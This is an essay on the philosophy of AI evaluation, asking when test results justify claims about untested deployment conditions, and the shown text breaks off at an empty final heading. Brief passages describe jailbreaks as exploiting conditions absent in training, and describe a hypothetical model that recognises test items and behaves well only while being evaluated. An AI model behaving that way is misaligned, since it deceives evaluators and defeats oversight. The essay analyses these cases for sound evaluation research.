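# When can evaluators justifiably assert claims about AI behaviour in untested conditions?

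## From a test result to a claim about untested conditions

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system observes how the system behaves under chosen conditions, to support a claim about it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) defines evaluation as "measuring and anticipating" the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. Evaluators measure what a system does in the test and anticipate what it will do in deployment, where it is used for real purposes with inputs and surroundings they do not control. Nobody has yet observed the system's behaviour in deployment, so it is difficult to know when the measurement justifies a claim about that behaviour.

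The difficulty is greater for learned systems, because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. An engineer can read a conventional backup program's code to find out when it deletes files. A large language model has no equivalent code to read, so evaluators give it tasks and observe what it does.

### An office agent

Take an invented case. A firm builds an office agent, a program that uses a language model to handle email, calendars and files. Evaluators write a rule for generating test tasks: short sessions, in English, inside a copy of a company's shared folders. They draw 1,000 tasks from the rule. The agent completes all of them and never deletes a file without permission. People at the firm then make four claims:

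- (a) The agent will not delete files without permission in further tasks drawn in the same way.
- (b) It will not do so in much longer sessions in another language.
- (c) It will not do so when it works on live databases with wider permissions.
- (d) The next version of the model will not do so either.

All four claims are about untested conditions, meaning combinations of input, surroundings and system version in which nobody has observed the behaviour. This includes (a), because task 1,001 is a new task.

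Something close to claim (d) appears in the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of inductive reasoning in which a developer infers that a new model is safe because its two predecessors ran safely in production for over a year and it meets or exceeds their results on safety benchmarks. The paper cautions that confidence in such an inference depends on how representative the test conditions were and how much they covered.

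Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls the step from observed cases to specified unobserved ones a projection. He insists that the warrant for a projection belongs to one particular inference, never to the test itself. The 1,000 clean runs may therefore be good evidence for (a) and poor evidence for (c), and asking whether the test was good without naming a claim leaves out the harder question of whether the runs support that claim.

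### Two inductions

Getting from the 1,000 tasks to a claim such as (c) takes two separate generalisations, one by the model and one by people. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, treat both as induction, the inference from observed to unobserved. The model generalises from its training data when it handles inputs that were not in that data. People generalise from the model's test score when they expect the model to do about as well in use.

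Spelda and Stritecky give the two inferences a common form, taken from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. If r per cent of the Fs observed so far have been Gs, then with high probability roughly r per cent of all Fs are Gs. For the model, the Fs are test items and the Gs are the items it handles correctly, so r is 100 for the office agent. For the people, the Fs are the settings in which someone has used a tested model, and the Gs are the settings that turned out to be enough like the test for its result to carry over. Their main proposition is that the model's r holds beyond the test only if the people's r holds as well.

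The two inductions therefore have very different sample sizes. The 1,000 tasks are 1,000 observations of the agent, but none of them shows whether a clean result in copied folders carries over to live databases. The evidence for that comes from earlier agents that were tested in copied folders and then used on live databases. A firm may have two or three such agents, or none, and testing the current agent on another 9,000 tasks from the same rule would not add to that number.

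Spelda and Stritecky describe the usual practice as a contract in which people deploy a model in return for an acceptable test score. They call the contract fragile because it holds only while deployment resembles the test. Standard machine learning theory assumes this resemblance by treating training, test and deployment cases as independent draws from a single fixed distribution. For claim (a), evaluators can make this assumption true because they draw the cases themselves. The remaining question is statistical: how high a failure rate is still compatible with 1,000 runs without a failure?

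For (b) and (c) they have no such control. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in the test and the mix in deployment. Spelda and Stritecky distinguish a covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, from a dataset shift, in which the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs changes. Moving to Portuguese is a covariate shift if the rules about permission stay the same. Moving to live databases may be a dataset shift, because an instruction to "clear out the old entries" might count as permission in a copied folder but not where the entries are a company's only record of its debts. Claim (d) raises a further problem because the system itself changes, though the tasks may stay the same.

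Ordinary training makes shifts more dangerous, because a model that only minimises its error picks up any feature that helps, including features that predict well only in the training and test data. Suppose that every protected file in the office agent's training and test folders happened to have "final" in its name. An agent that had learned to ask before deleting files with "final" in the name would pass all 1,000 tasks. Spelda and Stritecky discuss one remedy, invariant risk minimisation, which trains a model across several environments and keeps only the features that predict well in all of them. This widens the range of conditions in which the model can be expected to work, but people must still infer by induction that the next environment will vary no more than the earlier ones did.

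*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three requirements for inferring deployment behaviour from test performance: a sample large enough to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent the deployment distribution, and a result that reflects a lasting property of the system rather than an ability specific to the test items. In the example, claim (a) depends mostly on sample size, while the other claims need more than a large sample.

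### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume questioned such inferences in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, using the example of bread. The bread that a person ate in the past was nourishing. The person could observe its colour and texture, but not what made it nourishing. When another loaf looks the same, everyone expects it to nourish too. Hume asked what argument supports that expectation.

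Logic alone does not justify inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks the same as earlier loaves and fails to nourish. Experience does not justify it either, because every argument from experience assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, and using experience to support that assumption is circular. A developer who defends claim (b) by pointing out that test results have usually carried over to other languages is making the circular argument Hume described, since the defence assumes that the next case will resemble the earlier ones.

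*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the same point by counting. If there are n possible inputs with k possible outputs each, and someone has observed the outputs for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) complete assignments of outputs to inputs agree with everything observed. At any unobserved input, each possible output appears in k^(n−m−1) of these assignments, a share of 1/k. If each of the office agent's tasks has just two possible outcomes, an unauthorised deletion or none, then half of the assignments that fit the 1,000 clean results have a deletion at task 1,001. The share would still be half after a million clean results. Experience with earlier learning problems does not help either, since the paper shows that the same count applies to the step from past problems to the next one.

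The count gives equal weight to every assignment, including the vast majority that follow no pattern, but a trained model is not a table filled in at random. Ebtekar and his co-authors accept that both living things and machines often learn well. They conclude that any successful predictor starts with an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that did not come from the data. Hume's argument is limited in a similar way. It shows that none of the four claims can be justified without assumptions about how the unobserved resembles the observed, but it does not show that claim (c) is false, or even doubtful by everyday standards. Because it applies equally to all four claims, it gives no reason to trust (a) more than (d).

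The twentieth-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle that is closer to the problem evaluators face every day. Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. (*Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a university teaching page, sets out the argument with 1,000 emeralds.) The natural conclusion is that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a rival predicate, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

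Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, distinguishes this from Hume's problem. Hume questions the rule of inference itself, whereas Goodman can grant the rule and ask which predicates it may be used with, since "what has held so far will go on holding" yields contradictory predictions when the same observations are described in different words. Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, meaning that people may project predicates they have a history of projecting successfully, such as "green" but not "grue". Other philosophers look to natural kinds, the groupings that belong to the structure of the world, and leave it to science to find them. Hatef notes the obvious worry that science already relies on induction and so seems to need the distinction it is supposed to provide.

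Reynolds points out that evaluators constantly face descriptions that agree on every test item but predict different behaviour in use. A high score on legal questions might show general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions when the relevant text is supplied, or familiarity with the sources the questions came from. The office agent's 1,000 runs also fit several descriptions. The agent may respect permissions in general, or only when the user's instruction is recent, which matters for the long sessions of claim (b). If the tasks contained few situations in which a deletion would have been useful, it may have had no cause to delete anything. These descriptions are far less contrived than grue, and more tasks from the same rule may fail to distinguish them. Evaluators need evidence other than the score to favour one, such as tests that deliberately vary the suspect feature or knowledge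 of how the system works.

### Believing, asserting and acting

Hume expected critics to say that his own conduct refuted his doubts, since he presumably went on eating bread. He answered, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but said that as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. He was distinguishing what a person does from what the person has grounds to believe, and disputes about evaluation need the same distinction.

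An evaluator believes claim (c) if they take it to be true, and asserts it if they put it forward as true, in a report or to a customer. A person can do one without the other. Ferrari and Incurvati (2021) remark in *The Varieties of Agnosticism* that a person may answer "yes" to a question while disbelieving the answer. In a more honest case, an evaluator may privately believe (b) but decline to assert it in a document that strangers will rely on, if assertion has stricter requirements than belief.

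Acting is a separate matter, because the firm has to do something about the live databases whatever its evaluators believe. It can keep the agent away from them, give it read-only access, or run a trial with backups, and none of these choices requires believing (c). In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, the philosopher Graham Oppy has an opponent make a similar distinction about science, saying that one can accept a theory, in the sense of relying on it for predictions, without believing that it is true.

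Spelda and Stritecky's own proposal is best read as advice about how to act. They concede that nobody can show without circular reasoning that the contract between people and model is reliable. Instead, they offer a result of Schurz's about meta-induction, which is induction applied to the track records of prediction methods. The procedure weights each available method by its past success and predicts the weighted average. After n rounds with m methods, its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n). With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 0.085. This guarantee holds in any world, however irregular, but it only ensures that the procedure comes close to the best available method, even if all ten are bad at predicting which test results carry over. It therefore gives the firm a reason to prefer one method to another, but no reason to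 believe (c). The procedure also needs prompt and public records of how deployments went.

### Three views

A person suspends judgement on a claim when they have considered it and neither believe nor disbelieve it. Ferrari and Incurvati call this the minimal agnostic attitude, and keep the term "suspended judgement" for one or perhaps two of the more specific stances that build on it. They hold that someone who has never considered a question has no view on it, which is not the same as being agnostic about it. So an evaluator who never thought about other languages has not suspended judgement on (b). A person expresses the minimal attitude by answering "can't say". It requires neither a middling degree of confidence nor a continuing inquiry, although other philosophers have made each of these a condition of agnosticism. An evaluator might therefore think an unauthorised deletion on the live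 databases rather unlikely, have no plans to investigate, and still suspend judgement on (c) in this minimal sense.

According to *strong agnosticism*, evaluators should suspend judgement on all claims about untested conditions, including (a). According to *moderate agnosticism*, they may accept (that is, believe) claims about cases similar to the observed ones, but should suspend judgement on the rest. A moderate agnostic will normally accept (a), given enough tests, and suspend judgement on (c). Moderates may disagree about (b) and (d), because whether to accept them depends on what counts as similar. The *mechanism view* is the same as moderate agnosticism for similar cases, but on this view claims about dissimilar cases are also justified when an established account of what produces the behaviour covers them. Suppose the agent could delete a record only through a separate piece of software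 that requires a signed approval, and that software also guarded the live databases. A holder of the mechanism view could then accept (c) without any tests on the live databases.

"Strong" agnosticism means something different in evaluation than in the philosophy of religion. As Oppy uses the terms, strong agnosticism holds that reasonable people must suspend judgement on whether God exists, and weak agnosticism holds only that they may. In evaluation, strong and moderate agnosticism both require suspending judgement, but they differ over which claims this applies to.

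The mechanism view depends heavily on what counts as "established". Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents. Reynolds reports that hallucinations occurred on more than 17 per cent of queries in a later preregistered evaluation.

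## Strong agnosticism: suspend judgement on every untested case

A strong agnostic suspends judgement even on claim (a), which concerns only further tasks of the kind the office agent has already completed. Hardly anyone suspends judgement in this way about bread or bridges. A defender of the view therefore has to show either that predictions from past cases lack support in general, or that something about AI systems makes them harder to predict than everyday objects like these.

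### Many functions fit the same results

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the counting argument from single predictions to whole methods of prediction. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original versions in the 1990s. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, using only the results from earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. Averaged over the 8 histories, every method is wrong half the time, so a method that expects the past pattern to continue does no better than one that expects it to break.

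The full theorem concerns learning algorithms, which take a sample of labelled cases and return a rule for labelling others. If we give equal weight to every way the true labels could depend on the cases, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on cases outside its sample. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Cross-validation compares algorithms on held-out data and keeps the best one. On his reading, this is no more justified than keeping the worst.

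An evaluator who uses test results to make predictions is also following a method. After 1,000 clean runs, one method is to predict another clean run, and another is to predict a deletion. Both have the same average score over all the possibilities, so a strong agnostic sees no grounds for preferring either.

The equal weighting is the weak point here, as it is in the counting argument. Equal weights imply an even chance of a deletion at each of the office agent's new tasks, so the chance that the next ten all pass is 1 in 1,024. Anyone who accepted those weights should be almost certain that the agent will delete a file within ten tasks, which is incompatible with suspending judgement. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Schurz for the similar point that people who adopt such a distribution are certain in advance that the world is irregular. Wolpert answered his critics that anyone who claims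 that the real distribution favours their algorithm should show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to defend the equal weighting because he assumed it. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of a physical probability distribution over everything there is to learn.

A weaker theorem still holds without any weighting. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another algorithm performs well. This theorem supports strong agnosticism better, because whatever rule an evaluator uses to predict from test results, there is a possible agent for which that rule fails and a rival rule succeeds, and the evaluator cannot tell from the results alone which agent is being tested.

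It is hard to state a preference for simple patterns that would justify a prediction about an untested case. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round after 18 like the hours on a clock. An unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns every number unchanged, and so returns 0 for 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the three observations, but it returns 9 for 0. One recommendation from learning theory is to choose from a small family of functions, because a large family can fit almost anything. But each of these two functions belongs to a family of 361, so family size gives no reason to prefer either one.

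The same paper adapts Goodman's "grue" to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and fails in deployment, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Training a model on safe responses then equally trains it on saferous ones. Ebtekar and his co-authors say that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such an E.

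Two hypothetical models show how this affects black-box evaluation, in which evaluators see only inputs and outputs. One is a look-up table that stores a perfect answer to every test item and nothing else, so it would pass a test of ability without having any. The other detects test items and sends them to a well-behaved component, while a different component handles everything else. This model would pass a safety test but could do anything in deployment. Nobody thinks that current models are built like this, but if that belief comes from watching how models behave, it rests on another black-box evaluation with the same gap. Neural networks often do well on data unlike their training data, but this is not enough to rule out such models, because a model that does well on a second dataset may still fail on a third. An evaluator who dismisses the two hypotheticals is relying on an assumption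 about how models work, and could write that assumption down.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) derives a minimum error for estimates of deployment risk based on a model's outputs in testing. Suppose that one model is safe and another behaves identically except that it misbehaves on one kind of input. Inputs of this kind make up a share ε of the test and at least a share δ of deployment, just as snowy roads might be rare in a self-driving car's tests but common where its owner lives. Let L be the difference in the unsafe model's average harm between these inputs and the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m independent tests, any estimation method has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for one of the two models. With 1,000 tests, one such input in every 10,000 test items, half of all deployment inputs of this kind, and L equal to 1, the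 expected error is at least 0.11.

However, the bound depends heavily on δ. If deployment inputs come from the same source as test inputs, δ equals ε, and with 1,000 tests the bound is below 0.0001 for every value of ε. So Srivastava's result is a good reason to suspend judgement on claim (c), where the mix of cases changes, but hardly any reason to do so on claim (a).

### What an agent's behaviour leaves open

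The arguments so far treat the system as an arbitrary function, but people usually predict an agent's behaviour by working out what it wants and believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict this way from the agent's behaviour alone.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of the world and chose the decision that model rates highest. The model is a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from other variables and from unobserved background factors. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. The agent is "grounded" in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. The observer sees the situations, decisions and outcomes, but not the model.

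The observer then tries to predict the agent's choice in a changed environment. The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected outcomes after the change, according to the agent's model. Several models usually fit the same observations, so the observer can only calculate a range for the gap. If the whole range is above zero, the agent will not take the worse decision, whichever of these models it has. Bellot and his co-authors call an agent weakly predictable when the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable when the observer can rule out all but one.

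The running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell the types apart. Blood pressure is naturally at level 1 in two types and level 0 in the other three. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the outcomes under treatment 0 and then treatment 1, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a poor one.

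| Patient type | Natural level | Without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 2 of 5, 3 of 5 | 1 of 5, 4 of 5 | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 |

Models A and B agree about everything observed so far. Without the drug, an AI with either model prefers treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A still prefers treatment 1, but one with model B switches to treatment 0. The models differ only over types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at level 1. Across the models that fit the data, the gap in favour of treatment 1 ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

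With different numbers, the same calculation can justify a claim about an untested case. Let p be the share of patients who are naturally at level 1. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least p times the difference in success rates among those patients, minus (1 − p), because the other patients' response at level 1 is unknown. In this example p is 0.4 and the difference is 0.5 (both patients do well with treatment 1, one of the two with treatment 0), so the gap is at least 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which does not rule out treatment 0. If 80 per cent of patients had been at level 1 with the same success rates, the gap would be at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The observer could then say that the AI will not choose treatment 0 for patients on the drug, although nobody has watched it treat any. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind, and show that observing the agent in several environments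 narrows the range further.

Their results therefore count against a blanket refusal to predict, but they also show the limits of prediction. As p falls towards zero, the lower limit of the gap falls towards −1, the lowest possible value, so an observer learns little about a setting that the original environment almost never resembled. When the agent learns that something will change but nobody specifies how, the observer can never rule out any decision. "Live databases with wider permissions" is closer to this case than to the drug example, because it names a change without describing its effects.

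The predictions also depend on the agent's goal. If the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, and this notion agrees with the measured one in at least 90 per cent of the cases that measure as healthy, the lower limit for treatment 1 drops from −0.4 to −0.64. With no known connection between the two notions, the limit drops to −1. A strong agnostic can accept the mathematics and still decline to predict, because the theorems establish only that an agent will avoid certain decisions if it has an accurate model and a known goal, and goes on pursuing that goal after the change. The claim that a particular agent meets these requirements in a setting where nobody has observed it is another claim about an untested condition.

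### Systems that change during the study

Induction has worked best on things that stay the same while people study them. Astronomers recorded the movements of the same planets for centuries, long enough for someone to work out why they move as they do. AI developers, by contrast, keep replacing their models and the software that gives those models tools, instructions and permissions. If a firm wants a year of deployment records before it trusts an agent, but changes the underlying model every four months, it will never have a year of records for the agent it is using. Because the product keeps the same name, the records look like evidence about one system when they cover several. The pace of change may also become harder to forecast as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

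This is a good argument against claim (d) and against any safety claim with no time limit. It is weaker against claim (a). A stored model does not change, so a firm that keeps a fixed copy of the model and its surrounding software can collect evidence about that copy indefinitely. A firm that rents a model over the internet is worse off, because the provider may change it without notice.

Changes to AI systems also show only that the next version *may* behave differently. People can measure how much behaviour varies between versions, and it might vary little in the respects that matter. The argument is also an induction, since it expects developers to keep changing their systems because they have done so until now. Strong agnostics can accept this induction without contradiction, because their position concerns the behaviour of AI systems, not of developers. But if they trust a regularity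 in how companies behave, they need to explain why a regularity in a fixed piece of software deserves no trust at all.

### Does the view rule out too much?

If an evaluator runs task 500 again with the same folder, instruction and version of the agent, the output can still differ, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The counting argument appears to allow the evaluator to say in advance that the agent will not delete anything, since it treats the system as a function with exactly one output for each input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the corresponding point about learning. When labels depend partly on chance, the learner still has something to estimate even for cases already in the sample.

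Hume's argument applies even to a rerun with the randomness removed, because the rerun still happens later than the first run. Let E be "before midnight tonight". Every result so far then fits "safe" and "saferous" equally well, but the two descriptions disagree about a rerun tomorrow morning.

A strong agnostic could answer that the rerun is not an untested condition, because the input, surroundings and version are the same as before. That seems right because the date makes no difference to what the program does, but this is an assumption about how unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and it cannot be proved by logic alone. An agnostic who accepts it needs a reason to reject the similar assumption that task 1,001, which comes from the same rule as the other 1,000, is no more special than they were.

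The other option is to suspend judgement on reruns as well. Strong agnosticism doesn't let evaluators declare a system dangerous, though people tend to think of it as the cautious view because it doesn't let them declare one safe. If the agent had wiped a payroll folder in task 500, a consistent strong agnostic would have to suspend judgement on whether it would do so again in the same conditions.

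Giving up induction for AI while keeping it for bread, bridges and backup programs requires a reason specific to AI. Hume's argument and the no-free-lunch theorems don't provide one, because they apply to every subject. The speed of change is specific to AI, and for practical purposes so is the difficulty of working out what a learned system will do by inspecting it. But these two reasons mainly affect claims that go beyond the tested version or the tested kind of task.

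### Assumptions for one inference at a time

Hume supposed that every induction depends on a single principle, the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss an objection from the philosopher Elliott Sober, that every induction needs some assumption but not necessarily the same one. Similarly, everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that everyone has the same mother. The philosophers Samir Okasha and John Norton conclude that induction has no universal rules either, and that this blocks Hume's sceptical argument. On this local view, inferences about a subject are justified by what people know about that subject. Norton rejects every formal scheme for induction. Okasha makes an exception for Bayesian updating, the rule for revising degrees of belief in response to evidence, because its output depends on a person's initial opinions as well as on the data.

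An evaluator who asserts claim (a) has to defend two assumptions, both much narrower than the uniformity of nature: that the new tasks are drawn independently by the same rule as the old ones, and that the agent and its software stay the same. Claim (b) also requires that neither the language nor the length of a session affects how the agent treats permissions. There may be good evidence for the first two assumptions and none for those about language and length.

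Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this view to learning algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems concern algorithms whose only input is data. Many standard methods also need a model, which is the set of candidate rules that the user considers worth trying. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training sample. If there are N candidates and n independent examples from one distribution, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln N / 2n). With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, that is about 6 percentage points. The reverse method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, comes within the same margin of the worst candidate. The user therefore has a clear reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation, provided they have some reason to think the set contains a good rule. The no-free-lunch theorems remain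 true, because for any set of candidates there are situations in which none of them is good.

Claim (a) survives the counting argument for a similar reason. The evaluators picked the tasks at random, which gives them information that the count leaves out. If at least 1 per cent of the possible tasks end in a deletion, the chance of drawing 1,000 tasks and finding no deletions is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, however the deletions are arranged. The only probabilities in this calculation come from the random draw, so it needs no weights on the possible assignments of outcomes to tasks.

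*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) aims for a guarantee of this type for new failures. A developer tests a system on independent inputs and records the outputs. A failure counts as new if it does not match anything in the record, either exactly or by some looser measure of similarity. The guarantee would state, with a chosen level of confidence, that the probability of a new failure in the next session is below a chosen limit. It depends on the inputs being independent and on how the developer defines a failure and a new failure.

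A strong agnostic can respond by asking what justifies the assumptions. If the evidence for them is inductive, it needs assumptions of its own, and so on without end. Sober saw this difficulty, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede it. They say that the local approach replaces Hume's circle with a regress, and that fully justifying a learning algorithm's conclusions leads back to the original problem of induction. Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle because it doesn't make all inductive reasoning depend on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, though they agree that the local approach is closer to how researchers actually justify conclusions.

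Ebtekar and his co-authors try to avoid making any assumptions about the world. Their proposal builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. They compare it only with predictors that people could obtain using the information they have. A predictor that forecasts 1,000 clean runs followed by a deletion has to contain the number 1,000, and nobody could have known to put it there. The comparison gives a reason to keep expecting clean runs after a long series of them. But no computer can carry out the ideal method, and the guarantee, like Schurz's for meta-induction, only compares predictors with one another.

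The strong agnostic can also point to the limits of learning theory. Sterkenburg (2024) acknowledges in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the standard theory does not seem equipped to explain why deep neural networks, the kind of system behind the office agent, perform so well on new data. For the methods that the theory does cover, a user can state the set of candidate rules and ask whether that set is sensible. Nobody can yet do this convincingly for a large language model, so the evaluator lacks a theory for predicting how the agent will handle Portuguese or live databases.

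This is a serious objection to claims (b) and (c), but claim (a) does not depend on the missing theory. Learning theory needs more elaborate guarantees because a learning algorithm chooses its rule *after* seeing the data, and may choose one that fits the sample by luck. Sterkenburg notes that the law of large numbers is enough for a rule fixed in advance, because the error rate in the sample approaches the true one as the sample grows. Evaluators who test a finished agent on fresh tasks are in this simpler position, so they can estimate how often it behaves well on tasks drawn the same way without knowing why it does.

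A strong agnostic can therefore assert only a conditional version of claim (a), that if the tasks keep coming from the same rule and the agent stays the same, a high rate of deletions is very hard to reconcile with the results. An evaluator can check both conditions by reading the short program that generates the tasks and comparing the stored model with the copy that was tested. To keep suspending judgement after that, the strong agnostic has to doubt that a file on a disk will have the same effect tomorrow as it had today. That doubt is coherent, and Hume showed that no argument will remove it, but it isn't specific to AI.

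## Moderate agnosticism: accept claims about similar cases only

A moderate agnostic accepts claim (a) and needs a principled way to stop short of claim (c). Under this view, evaluators describe the tested range, meaning the conditions their evaluation sampled, in enough detail for a stranger to tell what lies inside it. They also state a similarity criterion, a rule for how close an untested case must be to the observed ones, and in which respects. They make no claim, favourable or unfavourable, about any case that fails the criterion.

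For the office agent, the tested range is any task that the task-generating rule can produce, run on the current version of the agent. Claim (a) falls within this range. Suppose the criterion allows new cases to differ in the subject and wording of the instructions, but not in language, session length, kind of storage, permissions or version. The evaluators must then suspend judgement on (b), (c) and (d). A looser criterion might admit sessions slightly longer than any tested, or a new version with one small correction. To admit (b), it would have to allow differences in both language and session length. How to choose the criterion is a separate problem.

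Evaluators have to state in their report where they stop making claims, because readers otherwise can't tell deliberate silence from an oversight. Reynolds suggests three possible verdicts on a projection: supported under a stated standard, defeated by specified evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or imprecise. The moderate agnostic's verdict on (c) is "unresolved". If the same agent had wiped a live table in an earlier trial, the verdict would be "defeated", and the evaluators should say so.

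The rule also prevents evaluators from extending claims to distant cases through a chain of similar ones. If the longest test session lasted 20 minutes, a 21-minute session is similar to it, a 22-minute session is similar to that, and so on up to a full working day. But the rule only covers cases similar to *observed* ones, and nobody observed the 21-minute session. Reynolds defends a more general principle, that having good grounds for each of two inferences does not always give good grounds for making one after the other. Uncertainty carries over from the first to the second, and both may depend on the same data.

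### Laws with a limited reach

The view has a precedent in the philosophy of physics. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, Nancy Cartwright (1994) argues that a law of physics can be true without being true everywhere. Mechanics predicts the path of a falling coin well, but it does much worse with a thousand-dollar bill that the wind carries across St Stephen's Square, an example she takes from Otto Neurath. Mechanics has a model for the pull of gravity on the bill but none for the action of the wind. The usual response, which Cartwright calls fundamentalism, is that a complete model exists in principle, even if nobody ever constructs it. She replies that the successes of mechanics, however precise, do not support this belief, because they show only that the theory is true in its domain. The bill does not refute mechanics either, because a theory is inapplicable rather than false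 where its models fit a situation too badly.

One of her examples shows how a regularity can depend on conditions that nobody arranged. A pulse of light usually spreads out as it travels down a glass fibre, until it runs into neighbouring pulses. In the right fibre, with a laser of matching power and frequency, a second effect narrows the pulse enough to cancel the spreading, and the pulse keeps its shape over very long distances. When engineers first tested the idea in 1980, the fibres and lasers they had happened to suit each other. Someone who worked only with that equipment could have concluded that such fibres generally preserve pulses. The office agent's clean record might likewise depend on some match between the agent and the copied folders that the evaluators don't know about.

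In a later symposium on her book *The Dappled World*, Cartwright says that even the most exact theories entitle people to assert only regularities that hold so long as nothing happens that the theories cannot represent. Experimenters and engineers try hard to screen out influences they cannot model, so the evidence for their theories comes from situations where this condition held. For example, a hospital that measures faint magnetic fields knows what to keep out, and puts the instrument in a metal room. Evaluators of a language model are worse placed to state such a condition, because nobody has a full list of what might change how an agent treats permissions.

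Cartwright also goes further than a moderate agnostic would, since she thinks some events may obey no law at all. Peter Lipton's *The Reach of the Law*, from the same symposium, separates this from a more modest conclusion. Where scientists have no successful model, they have no reason to believe that laws govern what happens. Taken alone, this perhaps supports only what Lipton calls "agnostic dappling", which is not knowing whether laws hold in the regions nobody has modelled. A long history of failed attempts might suggest that there are no laws to find, but the failures may equally be due to the limits of human intelligence. Moderate agnosticism about AI corresponds to agnostic dappling, since it leaves open whether the agent behaves well on live databases, behaves badly there, or follows no pattern at all.

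### Would the evidence have been different?

Lipton supports his verdict with a test that evaluators can also use. He says good inductive arguments often have a feature called counterfactual tracking, which means that the evidence would have been different if the conclusion had been false. For example, you believe a friend who says she has a headache because you are confident she would not have said so without one.

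Lipton applies the test in both directions. If some regions of the world are in fact lawless, scientists might have built more successful models had those regions been lawful, or the laws there might have been too complicated for anyone to work out. If laws in fact hold everywhere, scientists might have had just as many successes if some regions had been lawless, because the regions they have modelled may be the ones that would have stayed orderly. He concludes that neither the successes nor the failures bear effectively on whether laws hold everywhere.

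Claim (c) fails the test for the same reason. If the agent did delete live records without permission, some of the 1,000 runs in copied folders might have gone differently, because a single careless habit could cause deletions in both places. But all the runs might still have been clean if the deletions came from permissions that the agent never had in those runs. An evaluator who cannot tell which possibility is right should regard the clean runs as weak evidence for (c). The same test applies to pessimistic claims. Nobody has managed to predict the agent's behaviour on live databases, but this is weak evidence that it is erratic there, since a perfectly regular agent might have been just as hard to predict.

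Whether claim (a) passes depends on how the evaluators word it. It passes if they claim that fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks drawn from the rule end in a deletion, because at a rate of 1 per cent or more they would almost certainly have seen one. It fails if they claim only that task 1,001 will go well, because the previous 1,000 runs would probably have looked the same even if that task were about to end in a deletion. A moderate agnostic should therefore assert the claim about the rate, and be as confident about the next task as the rate allows.

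### What an agnostic can still assert

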